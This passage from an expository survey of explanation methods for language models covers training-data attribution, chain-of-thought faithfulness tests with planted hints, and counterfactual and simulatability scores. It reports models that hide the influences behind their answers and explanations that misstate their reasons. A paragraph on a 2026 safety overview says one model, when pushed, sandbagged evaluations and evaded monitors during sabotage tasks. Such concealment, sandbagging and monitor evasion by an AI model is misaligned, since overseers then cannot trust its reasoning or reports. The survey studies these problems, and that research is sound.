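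Suppose either of two documents is enough to teach the model a fact. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, as it did with phrases. If each random subset contains half of the data, adding one document helps only when the other is missing, which is half the time, so each gets a weight of about 0.5 (ignoring the last term). With ten such documents, each helps only when the other nine are all missing, and its weight falls to about 0.002. A fact that appears throughout the training data may therefore have no single document that explains it. Smaller subsets raise the weights, because with a tenth of the data the other nine documents are all missing 39% of the time.

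Ilyas and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images, they trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data, at about 17 seconds each on one graphics processor. The method's predictions for models trained on new random subsets correlated with the actual outputs at more than 0.99. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 selected training images was enough to make models get the answer wrong. The weights the method gives to training images describe what this training procedure tends to produce, not one particular model. Hundreds of thousands of training runs are impractical for a large language model. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating each document's effect from gradients, which requires access to the model's own weights.

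### Does resemblance agree with influence?

Studies of language models have begun to directly compare the training examples that resemble an output with those that caused it, usually for facts that a model learned in a short extra round of training. *TRAK* (2023) describes the aim of such "fact tracing" as finding the training examples that cause a model to produce a fact. But the benchmark it uses scores a method by whether it finds texts that express the fact, so a method can score well by finding texts that resemble the output but did not cause it.

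Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, used that benchmark's data for a removal test. They took 50 facts that mT5-small, a model with 300 million weights, had learned from 1.56 million training examples, of which annotators' labels linked 11,522 to these facts. They removed 11,522 examples in several different ways, retrained the model, and compared its accuracy with that of models retrained on all the data:

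| Examples removed | Share of the labelled examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (points) | Fall on other facts of the same types (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those labelled as stating the facts | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| Those that BM25 ranked highest | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| Those that the best gradient method ranked highest | 28% | 46 | 14 |

Standard errors for the 50 facts are 3 to 5 points, and the first two rows come from three training runs each, compared with eight for the last. The gap is still far too large to be noise. BM25 found most of the texts that state the facts, but removing the texts it found did much less damage than removing a set in which only about a quarter of the texts state the facts.

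The last column suggests part of the reason. According to Yu and colleagues, the gradient method also selects examples that teach the model how to answer a type of question. For a question about one person's birthplace, these might be texts about other people's birthplaces. Such examples influence the answer, but few people would call them its source. Someone who asks where a model got a fact may want the text that states it, even if the model could have answered without that text.

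*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in three models with 1 to 8 billion weights. BM25 placed 78% to 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS, a gradient method, placed 4% to 17% there. But after retraining without BM25's top ten examples, the models still gave 36% to 49% of the facts correctly, compared with 29% to 37% after retraining without LESS's top ten.

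In another test, they planted errors, such as replacing "Italy" with "Canada" in some of the answers. One model's output then gave Canada as the place where Pietro Ferrero had died. When they removed BM25's top ten examples for each planted error and retrained, 18% to 27% of the wrong answers remained. With the examples picked by a method that compares the direction of gradients, 1% to 13% remained. Another gradient method did worse than BM25 on two of the three models, so access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee a better way to find the examples that caused an output.

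Searching by resemblance works best when the wording is distinctive. Yu and colleagues also taught a model made-up functions with names that appeared nowhere else. On average, BM25 found at least 89% of the documents that defined them, even among decoys that imitated the question. The type of resemblance matters too. *Rewriting History* (2025) replaced documents during a model's initial training. Those that BM25 selected seemed to matter more than an equal number selected by DPR, a search method based on embeddings.

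Even without retraining, researchers can check whether the methods agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of them on seven models and five tasks. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on embeddings. The paper also tested how often one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Between different families of methods, accuracy passed 65% only for word overlap and embeddings. When two rankings differ this much, at most one can be close to the true order of influence, and this comparison can't show which.

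### Whether examples help people

No published experiment seems to have tested whether similar cases or training documents help people predict a language model's answers or catch its mistakes. Studies of other prediction systems have had conflicting results. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people worked on two prediction tasks with an AI system that was right in 62.5% of the cases shown. They did better than either people or the system alone when the explanations were examples, but not when the explanations pointed to features of the input. With feature explanations, they did worse than people without AI advice when the system was wrong.

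*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also found that people made better use of correct advice with examples than with features, but it warns that good examples can mislead people. It cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which features, but not examples, helped people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones.

Other studies ask users for their opinion. *AIDE* (2024) introduces a method that selects examples to suit the user's purpose, such as investigating a wrong prediction. Participants rated whether the explanation helped them understand the prediction. Such ratings measure plausibility. To find out whether examples help people understand a language model, researchers would have to ask people to predict its replies to new prompts, and compare the people who had seen the examples with the people who hadn't.

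## Asking the model for its reasons

The quickest way to find out why a model gave an answer is to ask it. If someone asked Gemma why it gave the range of `randomNum` as 2 to 9, it would write a fluent reply, perhaps that it had forgotten to add `min` at the end. A model's account of why it gave an output is called a self-explanation. It may be true, but an investigator should check it against other evidence. Here that evidence is the renaming experiment, which showed that the parameter names affected the answer, so an explanation that didn't mention them would leave out a cause.

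The model generates an account of its reasons like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the account matches what caused the answer. Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning can influence the answer because it is part of the text that the model continues, whereas an explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it.

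Experiments can test whether the reasoning influences the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes how Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. The effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task. Outsiders can run such tests only on models that still allow prefill. Even if the reasoning does influence the answer, it may omit other influences.

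### Planting a cue

To look for such omissions, researchers plant a cue and measure its effect. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches its answer to D, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete account would mention it. The score is

$$\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

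Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. Young reports that they found suggested answers and other biasing features of a prompt systematically changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training made models use hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

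Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and similar hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Young used two automated methods to judge the reasoning. The first searched for phrases such as "professor believes" and passed cases without a match to a panel of three models. The second used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it.

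| What the hint said | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
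| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

By Claude Sonnet 4's judgments, the overall rate of acknowledging hints was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of weights a model used was only weakly related to its rate. These rates are much higher than Chen and colleagues', but the two studies aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both, had a rate of 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the difference may come from more explicit hints, an updated version of the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledging a hint.

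That standard greatly affects the rates in the table. For the professor hint, the two methods differ by 43 points, presumably because the reasoning often mentioned the professor but then gave other grounds for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest rate of the 12 models by one method and the seventh highest by the other.

How often a model reports a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's score on certain hints may therefore be a poor guide to how reliably it reports other influences.

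A switch can also happen by chance. With four options, a model that is unsure of its answer may pick the hinted one without using the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and by making them open-ended, so a random guess is unlikely to match the hinted answer.

Researchers disagree about what an omission proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might prompt the model to look for arguments for D, and those arguments might then determine its answer. An account that gave only the arguments would be incomplete but not false, and it might still help someone predict other answers. But it would mislead a user who wanted to know whether the model was deferring to authority.

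Users may see only the final reply, which usually doesn't mention the hint. Young searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that they leave the hint out because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for an explanation.

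### When hints stop working

The planted-cue test can only score answers that a hint has changed, so it has little to measure if newer models resist hints. Suppose hints change 2% of a model's answers to 498 questions, which leaves ten cases. If the reasoning mentions the hint in half of them, the standard error of that rate is 16 percentage points. The model was probably unsure about those ten questions, so they may not represent its other answers. Resisting hints is desirable, but it doesn't show that the model explains its answers faithfully, because other things in the prompt still influence those answers.

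Most of Young's hints still worked. On average, they changed between 20% and 45% of a model's answers, and the most easily swayed model, Qwen3.5-27B, was one of the newest. But the sixth hint, which moved the hinted answer to the top of the list of options, changed only about 3% of answers, or roughly 15 per model, and Young left it out of the comparison between hints. Young didn't test the strongest commercial models, so these results don't show how often hints sway them. Researchers can change more answers by making hints more forceful, but models may also be more likely to mention a forceful hint in their reasoning, which would raise the score.

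Researchers also ask whether someone reading the reasoning can detect a particular kind of behaviour, a property they call monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected during sabotage tasks.

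OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. The results show that reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than it was for Sol, but not that Astra's reasoning usually conceals what drove its answers. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning.

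### Comparing stated reasons with measured ones

A planted cue tests whether a model's account mentions that cue, but not whether the reasons the account gives are true. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, check for both omitted influences and false reasons by measuring the influence of everything the question already contains.

Researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 responses. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

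To do this systematically, Matton and colleagues have another model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders. GPT-4o then writes versions of the question that change or remove one concept at a time. If *P*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* to the original question and *P*<sub>j</sub>(*y*) its probability in the *j*th of *k* edited versions, the concept's effect is

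$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{y}P_j(y)\,\ln\frac{P_j(y)}{P_0(y)}$$

The inner sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as the edit changes them more. For the gender swap, it is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42.

GPT-4o also reads the explanations to find what share of them cite the concept as an influence on the answer. For gender this share is 0. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between the measured effects and these shares. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in proportion, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if the explanations tend to cite the concepts that have the least effect.

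Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version of a question and used a statistical model that pools information from similar concepts across questions. They tested 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90% intervals:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
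| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The explanations partly reflected the measured effects. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, scored highest, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the models.

The individual cases are more informative than the scores. One question described two men helping with a bake sale, a rich man checking the oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked which was "generally incompetent". All three models almost always replied that the answer was undetermined, and both GPT models said this was because the situation was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help, although the situation was no less ambiguous. So the mention of wealth had contributed to their refusal to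 choose. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, but their experiment doesn't test that directly.

GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question, even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had a large effect on its answers. The correlation was still high because the explanations always mentioned what the two men were doing, which had an even larger effect. A model can therefore score well while its explanations omit the influence a user would most want to know about.

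In one medical question, a 19-year-old had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, 0.32, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations, though it always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

Low measured effects are harder to interpret than high ones. Matton and colleagues change one concept at a time, so their method, like leave-one-out, can miss the effect of two symptoms when either alone is enough for the diagnosis. An explanation that cites both would then look unfaithful even though the model used them, unless the investigator also removed both together. The nursing example, where the explanations omitted gender, doesn't have this problem, because changing gender alone changed the answers.

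### Asking the model for a counterfactual

A user can ask the model how the input would have to differ for it to give another answer, instead of asking for its reasons. The reply is a self-generated counterfactual, and the user can test whether the counterfactual is valid by running the model on the edited input. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. The model might say that it would have predicted a low risk if his blood pressure had been 110. If that is false, a doctor could base a treatment on a change that makes no difference to the prediction.

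The check has to take place in a new conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, show why with a school maths problem about the weight of a box of sweets. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 16 pounds. They then asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed one quantity from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When they gave it the revised problem in a new conversation, it answered 26.

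If the earlier messages are still there, the model can simply repeat the 25 that the user asked for. The counterfactual is a claim about what the model would have answered if it had received the edited input in the first place, and in that case there would have been no earlier messages to copy from. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues measured validity for a Llama model of this size both ways:

| Task | New conversation | Earlier messages included |
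|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 94% | 86% |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 87% | 69% |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 67% | 99% |
| School maths problems | 13% | 61% |

The earlier messages raised validity on two tasks and lowered it on the other two, so there is no simple way to correct for them. Validity was low for maths partly because of ordinary arithmetic errors, and not only because of a failure of self-knowledge. The model had to produce a problem with one particular number as its answer, then solve it without writing out any steps.

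A valid edit may still be uninformative. Someone who asks what would have made a house worth more than $1.5 million learns little from the answer "if it were a mansion". To measure this, Mayne and colleagues needed to know the smallest edit that would have changed the model's prediction, which is usually impossible to find for free text. So they built three small datasets that contain every possible combination of a few features. The income dataset, for example, has 1,920 people, one for each combination of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. They asked each of seven models for a prediction on every combination, which showed them everywhere that each model's answer changes.

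They measured distance by taking each feature's change as a share of its range and averaging over the features. If *z* is the original input, *z*′ the model's proposed edit and *z*<sub>M</sub> the nearest input with a different prediction, the overshoot is

$$d(z,z') - d(z,z_M)$$

Ages in the income dataset run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years. Suppose adding 5 years to someone's age would have changed the prediction, but the model proposed adding 20. With two features, the distances are (5/79)/2 ≈ 0.03 and (20/79)/2 ≈ 0.13, so the overshoot is about 0.10, or 10% of the largest possible distance.

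When Mayne and colleagues simply asked for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 produced valid edits every time, but they overshot by an average of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When o3 had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Across all models and datasets, fewer than 3% of edits were the smallest that would have worked.

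They then asked the models for the smallest edit that would change the prediction, and gave them the distance measure. Average validity on the income dataset fell from 97% to 36%. Most edits were too small to change the prediction. The edits that worked were very close to the smallest possible, and o3's average overshoot was 0.02 or less on each dataset. No model found the smallest valid edit more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

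Mayne and colleagues tested whether unstable predictions had made the task impossible. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid edits were invalid under every wording, which suggests that instability does not explain most of them. Difficulty with the distance measure could explain some failures by weaker models, but not o3's, since o3 correctly picked the closest of four inputs in all 1,000 trials.

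The remaining possibility is that the models can't predict their own answers, or don't try to. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, which is itself a kind of testimony, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared distances correctly but never considered what it would predict for the edited input. Explicit instructions to make such predictions raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training rewards knowledge of the outside world but not a model's predictions of how it would behave in a separate conversation. They leave open whether different training would help.

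### Why another study found better results

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026) seems more encouraging. It tested ten models with between 1 and 72 billion weights. Each model classified a text, made a minimal edit intended to change its classification, and then classified the edited text. On film reviews, the share of edits that succeeded, averaged over three prompts, rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points.

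Model size can't explain why these results are so much better than those of Mayne and colleagues. When asked for minimal edits to the house-price data, Llama 3.3 70B produced valid ones 15% of the time. In the 2026 study, the closely related Llama 3.1 70B reached 82% on film reviews and 87% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, using the basic prompt. Model size does help to explain why only the 2026 study found a clear benefit from scale, since most of the gain came among models smaller than any that Mayne and colleagues tested.

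Validity depends much more on the task. With the same model and measure, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that it ranged from 13% on maths to 94% on film-review sentences. The sentiment of a review is easy to change, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" moves it well past the point where the classification changes. With incomes or house prices, the prediction changes at a particular combination of numbers, and a cautious edit can easily stop short of it.

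The 2026 study also measures minimality differently, by how much of the original text the edit preserves. It doesn't look for the smallest edit that would have worked. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" alters one word and counts as a small edit, even if "slow" would also have changed the classification. The study therefore can't detect the kind of overshoot that Mayne and colleagues found. Its results show that large models can usually change their own classification of a text when asked, but not that they can identify the smallest change needed.

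The study also tested a prompt that made the model list the words responsible for its classification and then change only those. In 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, the edits from this prompt overlapped most with the evidence that human annotators had marked. The paper describes these edits as less faithful, but its figures only partly support this. The prompt gave more valid edits than the basic one in 11 combinations and fewer in 9, including every combination with a Qwen model of 14 billion weights or more. The difference is clearer when the comparison is with a prompt that kept the model's original classification in the conversation while it wrote the edit, which gave more valid edits in 13 combinations and fewer in 6.

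Asking the larger Qwen models first for the words responsible for a classification produced edits that mostly looked more like human reasons but changed the classification less often. The explanations became more plausible but less faithful, and a reader could discover this only by running the edited texts through the model.

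## Scoring explanations by how well they predict behaviour

Running the model on an edited text tests one counterfactual at a time. A general explanation covers more cases, because a reader can apply it to questions the model hasn't answered yet. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The reader will expect another "yes" to "Can penguins fly?", and if the model answers "no", the explanation has led the reader to a wrong prediction. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce counterfactual simulatability, the standard that Karvonen and colleagues later adopted for judging explanations.

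They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Language models then wrote related questions that the explanation seemed likely to settle, and crowd workers inferred from the explanation what the model would answer to each one. If the workers decided that the explanation didn't settle a question, Chen and colleagues left it out, and about 59% of the questions remained. Their main score, precision, is the share of these on which the model's answer matched the inference:

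$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x') = f(x')\bigr]$$

*C* is the set of remaining questions, *h*(*x*′) is the reader's inference, and *f*(*x*′) is the model's answer. The term in the sum is 1 if the inference and the answer agree and 0 if they don't.

An explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question could easily reach perfect precision, so Chen and colleagues add a second score, generality. It is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions for which an explanation predicts an answer. The statement "Humans do not consume meat" is false, but it is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork".

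Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that it is not hard to find pork belly there. Explanations the models wrote before answering were no more precise overall than those they wrote afterwards.

Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible the explanations were. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02). Different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at nearly 0.4, so noise in the ratings can't account for this. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations any better at predicting its behaviour.

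### Subtracting what the observer already knew

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without the explanations. People can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing, and more by using general knowledge. Someone who hadn't read the model's explanation that all birds can fly would probably have predicted its answer about penguins correctly. Chen and colleagues also told the crowd workers to follow the explanation wherever it applied, so precision measures how consistently a model's answers match its explanation more than how much a reader learns from it.

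The remedy is to have an observer make each prediction twice, without the explanation and with it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, do this with both people and language models as observers. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide it by the largest gain that was possible:

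$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Suppose an observer predicts 1,000 answers and gets 80% right without explanations and 87% right with them. The gain is 7 points, and the normalised gain is 0.07 / 0.20 = 35%. The observer made 200 mistakes without explanations and 130 with them. The explanations could have corrected 100 mistakes and caused 30 new ones, for a net reduction of 70. A rise from 50% to 57% is also a gain of 7 points, but the normalised gain is only 14% because the observer started with more mistakes.

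The normalised gain is 1 if explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they leave accuracy unchanged, and negative if they lower it. It becomes unstable when the observer is already nearly perfect. A rise in accuracy from 96% to 97% gives a gain of 0.25, although it adds only ten correct answers per thousand.

### What explanations added for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues applied this measure to 18 models in January 2026, using 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each of seven datasets. For six of the datasets, the model predicts something about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave or whether someone earns more than $50,000. The seventh consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups.

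For each pair, the model under test answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models then acted as observers. Each saw the first case, the answer to it and the second case, and predicted the model's answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The table gives the average accuracy of the five observers for the models with the lowest and highest normalised gains, and for three commercial models:

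| Model under test | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

All 18 models had positive gains. Among the Qwen models, the normalised gain rose steadily with size, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. A setting that made models reason for longer hardly helped. For the Qwen models, observers learned more from the explanation in the reply than from the full written reasoning, which was about five times as long. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the relevant signal may be harder to find in a longer text.

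Some of the remaining errors come from random variation in the models' answers, which no explanation can predict. Mayne and colleagues sampled two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an observer who always knew the most likely answer. That observer would reach a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations achieved 36% and 35%, less than half of the possible gain for each model.

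The score also depends on the observer. Without explanations, the five observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. The explanations therefore helped partly by correcting the observers' tendency to predict change too often. The two strongest observers had less of this tendency and gained about 5 points, compared with 11 to 12 for the other three. Their normalised gain was also smaller, at a little under a quarter compared with about a third, although the strong and weak observers didn't make the same number of predictions. An even stronger observer might gain less.

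### Explanations that left every observer wrong

Explanations can improve predictions on average even when some of them mislead. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. Across the ten models for which they report it, the rate of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model.

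In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted the second answer wrongly and missed that the victims' sex mattered.

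This count includes every case where all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it, so it doesn't establish that the explanation caused the errors. Random variation in the answers may also account for some of these cases. Comparing each observer's two predictions would show how often an explanation changed a correct prediction into a wrong one.

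Mayne and colleagues then checked whether these failures were concentrated in sensitive subjects, as they would be if models had learned to hide biased reasoning. For the income predictions, highly misleading explanations were more likely when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. They conclude that the failures occur mainly because it is difficult to describe how the relevant factors affect an answer.

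The moral dilemmas fit this conclusion less well. Averaged over all models, the normalised gain was 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on the dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the gain was negative for some models, including Gemma 3 12B at −30%, so observers would have predicted that model's behaviour better without its explanations.

### Which related inputs to test

The score depends heavily on which related inputs the investigator chooses. Suppose the model's answer stays the same in 95% of the pairs. An observer who always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time, so an explanation can improve accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. If the answer changes in half of the pairs, the same observer is right half the time, and an explanation can improve accuracy by up to 50 points.

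Inputs that are too different cause another problem. In an example from Chen and colleagues' study, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer needs to know the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, so a wrong prediction wouldn't show that the explanation was wrong.

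An edit can also create a case that makes no sense. Matton and colleagues' method changes one concept at a time. When Mayne and colleagues applied it to their own data, it produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later, and an executive who earned less than $3,000 a month.

Mayne and colleagues avoided this by pairing each case with another from the same dataset. They first sorted numbers into ranges, such as ages 25 to 54, and then looked for cases that differed in at most two features. The patients and employees in these six datasets have between 8 and 13 features each. They also balanced each group of similar cases, so that it contained people with different true outcomes. This probably made the model's answers change more often and left more room for explanations to help. (They constructed the pairs of moral dilemmas separately, by changing how many of each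 kind of person were in each group.)

In a further test on one model, Qwen 3 32B, the normalised gain fell as the cases were allowed to differ in more features. An explanation of one prediction may describe how the model weighs the facts of that case, but a reader can't safely extend it to someone with a different age, job and education.

The kind of material matters even more. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the seven datasets with written questions about social stereotypes, the normalised gain fell from about 35% for both Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B to 9.4% and 2.9% respectively. The overall scores of 11 to 37% therefore describe explanations of decisions based mostly on table-like data, and can't be applied to whatever a chatbot's users ask.

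Chen and colleagues' choice of questions favours explanations in a different way. They kept only questions that the explanation settles, so omitting an important factor does not lower an explanation's score. Mayne and colleagues chose their pairs without reference to the explanation, so an explanation that omits the one feature that changed the answer gives the observer no help and scores lower.

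### Summaries and medical advice

An observer can't be expected to predict the exact wording of a model's free-text reply. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead split an explanation into small pieces of information and check how many appear in the model's reply to a related input.

For example, a model might explain that a good news summary should include the key event and any important quotations. Another model then finds or writes a different article that contains both. If the first model's summary mentions the event but leaves out the quotations, the explanation scores 50%. For medical questions, the explanation links details about the patient to advice. A related question must contain the same details, and the score is the share of the advice that the model repeats in its answer.

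With human judges, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations scored 81% to 89% for news summaries but only 51% to 59% for medical advice. With automated judging of three models, the scores were 66% to 93% for summaries and 46% to 66% for advice. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills, such as summarising, better than decisions that rely on stored knowledge.

They also point out that small changes can matter more in medicine. A model might advise someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up more thoroughly. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might instead tell them to stop taking it. The original explanation then fails to predict the new advice, but the model may have good reasons for the change.

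Part of the difference may come from the method. The model used to split the explanations into pieces split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. In one case, it listed a suspected cause as a symptom. Only 52 of the 90 related medical questions contained all the patient details that the explanation required.

The evaluation also lacks a comparison with an observer who hasn't read the explanation. Almost anyone would predict that a news summary mentions the key event, so an explanation can score well by describing what every summary does. The medical explanations commit the model to specific advice, which makes them easier to contradict but potentially more informative. The large gap in scores between the two tasks therefore shows that the model's behaviour matched one kind of explanation more often than the other, but not which kind readers learned more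 from.

### Explanations of surprising behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues compared predictions made with and without explanations, using behaviour that an automated investigation had picked out as unexpected, such as the error about `randomNum`. They asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their behaviour. Observers then read either the conversation alone or the conversation and the model's explanation, and predicted whether particular edits to the prompt would change the behaviour.

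The explanations did not improve predictions for either model or for any of the five observers, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differed. One study used classification decisions about structured cases, and the other used unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts.

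There are good reasons to expect such a difference. When a model predicts someone's income, the prompt lists about a dozen facts, and an explanation that picks out the three or four most important ones narrows the possibilities greatly. In an open-ended conversation, the cause may be any phrase in the prompt, even one unrelated to the subject. A mistake is also harder for a model to explain than a judgment. If Gemma could identify the names `max` and `min` as the source of its error, it might not have made it.

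Mayne and colleagues' results also support this, because their gains were much smaller on the written questions about stereotypes than on the structured cases. But the two studies also differ in what the observer sees without the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues' observers read the model's whole reply, which often contains some of its reasoning, and the edit they had to judge already named a possible cause, so an explanation had less to add. Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving the same observers both kinds of task and varying how much of the original reply they see.

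### Whether a model knows more about itself than outsiders do

A self-explanation can help an observer predict a model's behaviour without reporting anything that only the model could know. Another model might have given an equally useful explanation from general knowledge of how such decisions are usually made. Researchers say a model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence can't.

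Mayne and colleagues tested this by swapping explanations. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same case. The observers also came from other families. The table gives the normalised gain for the three best models in each family:

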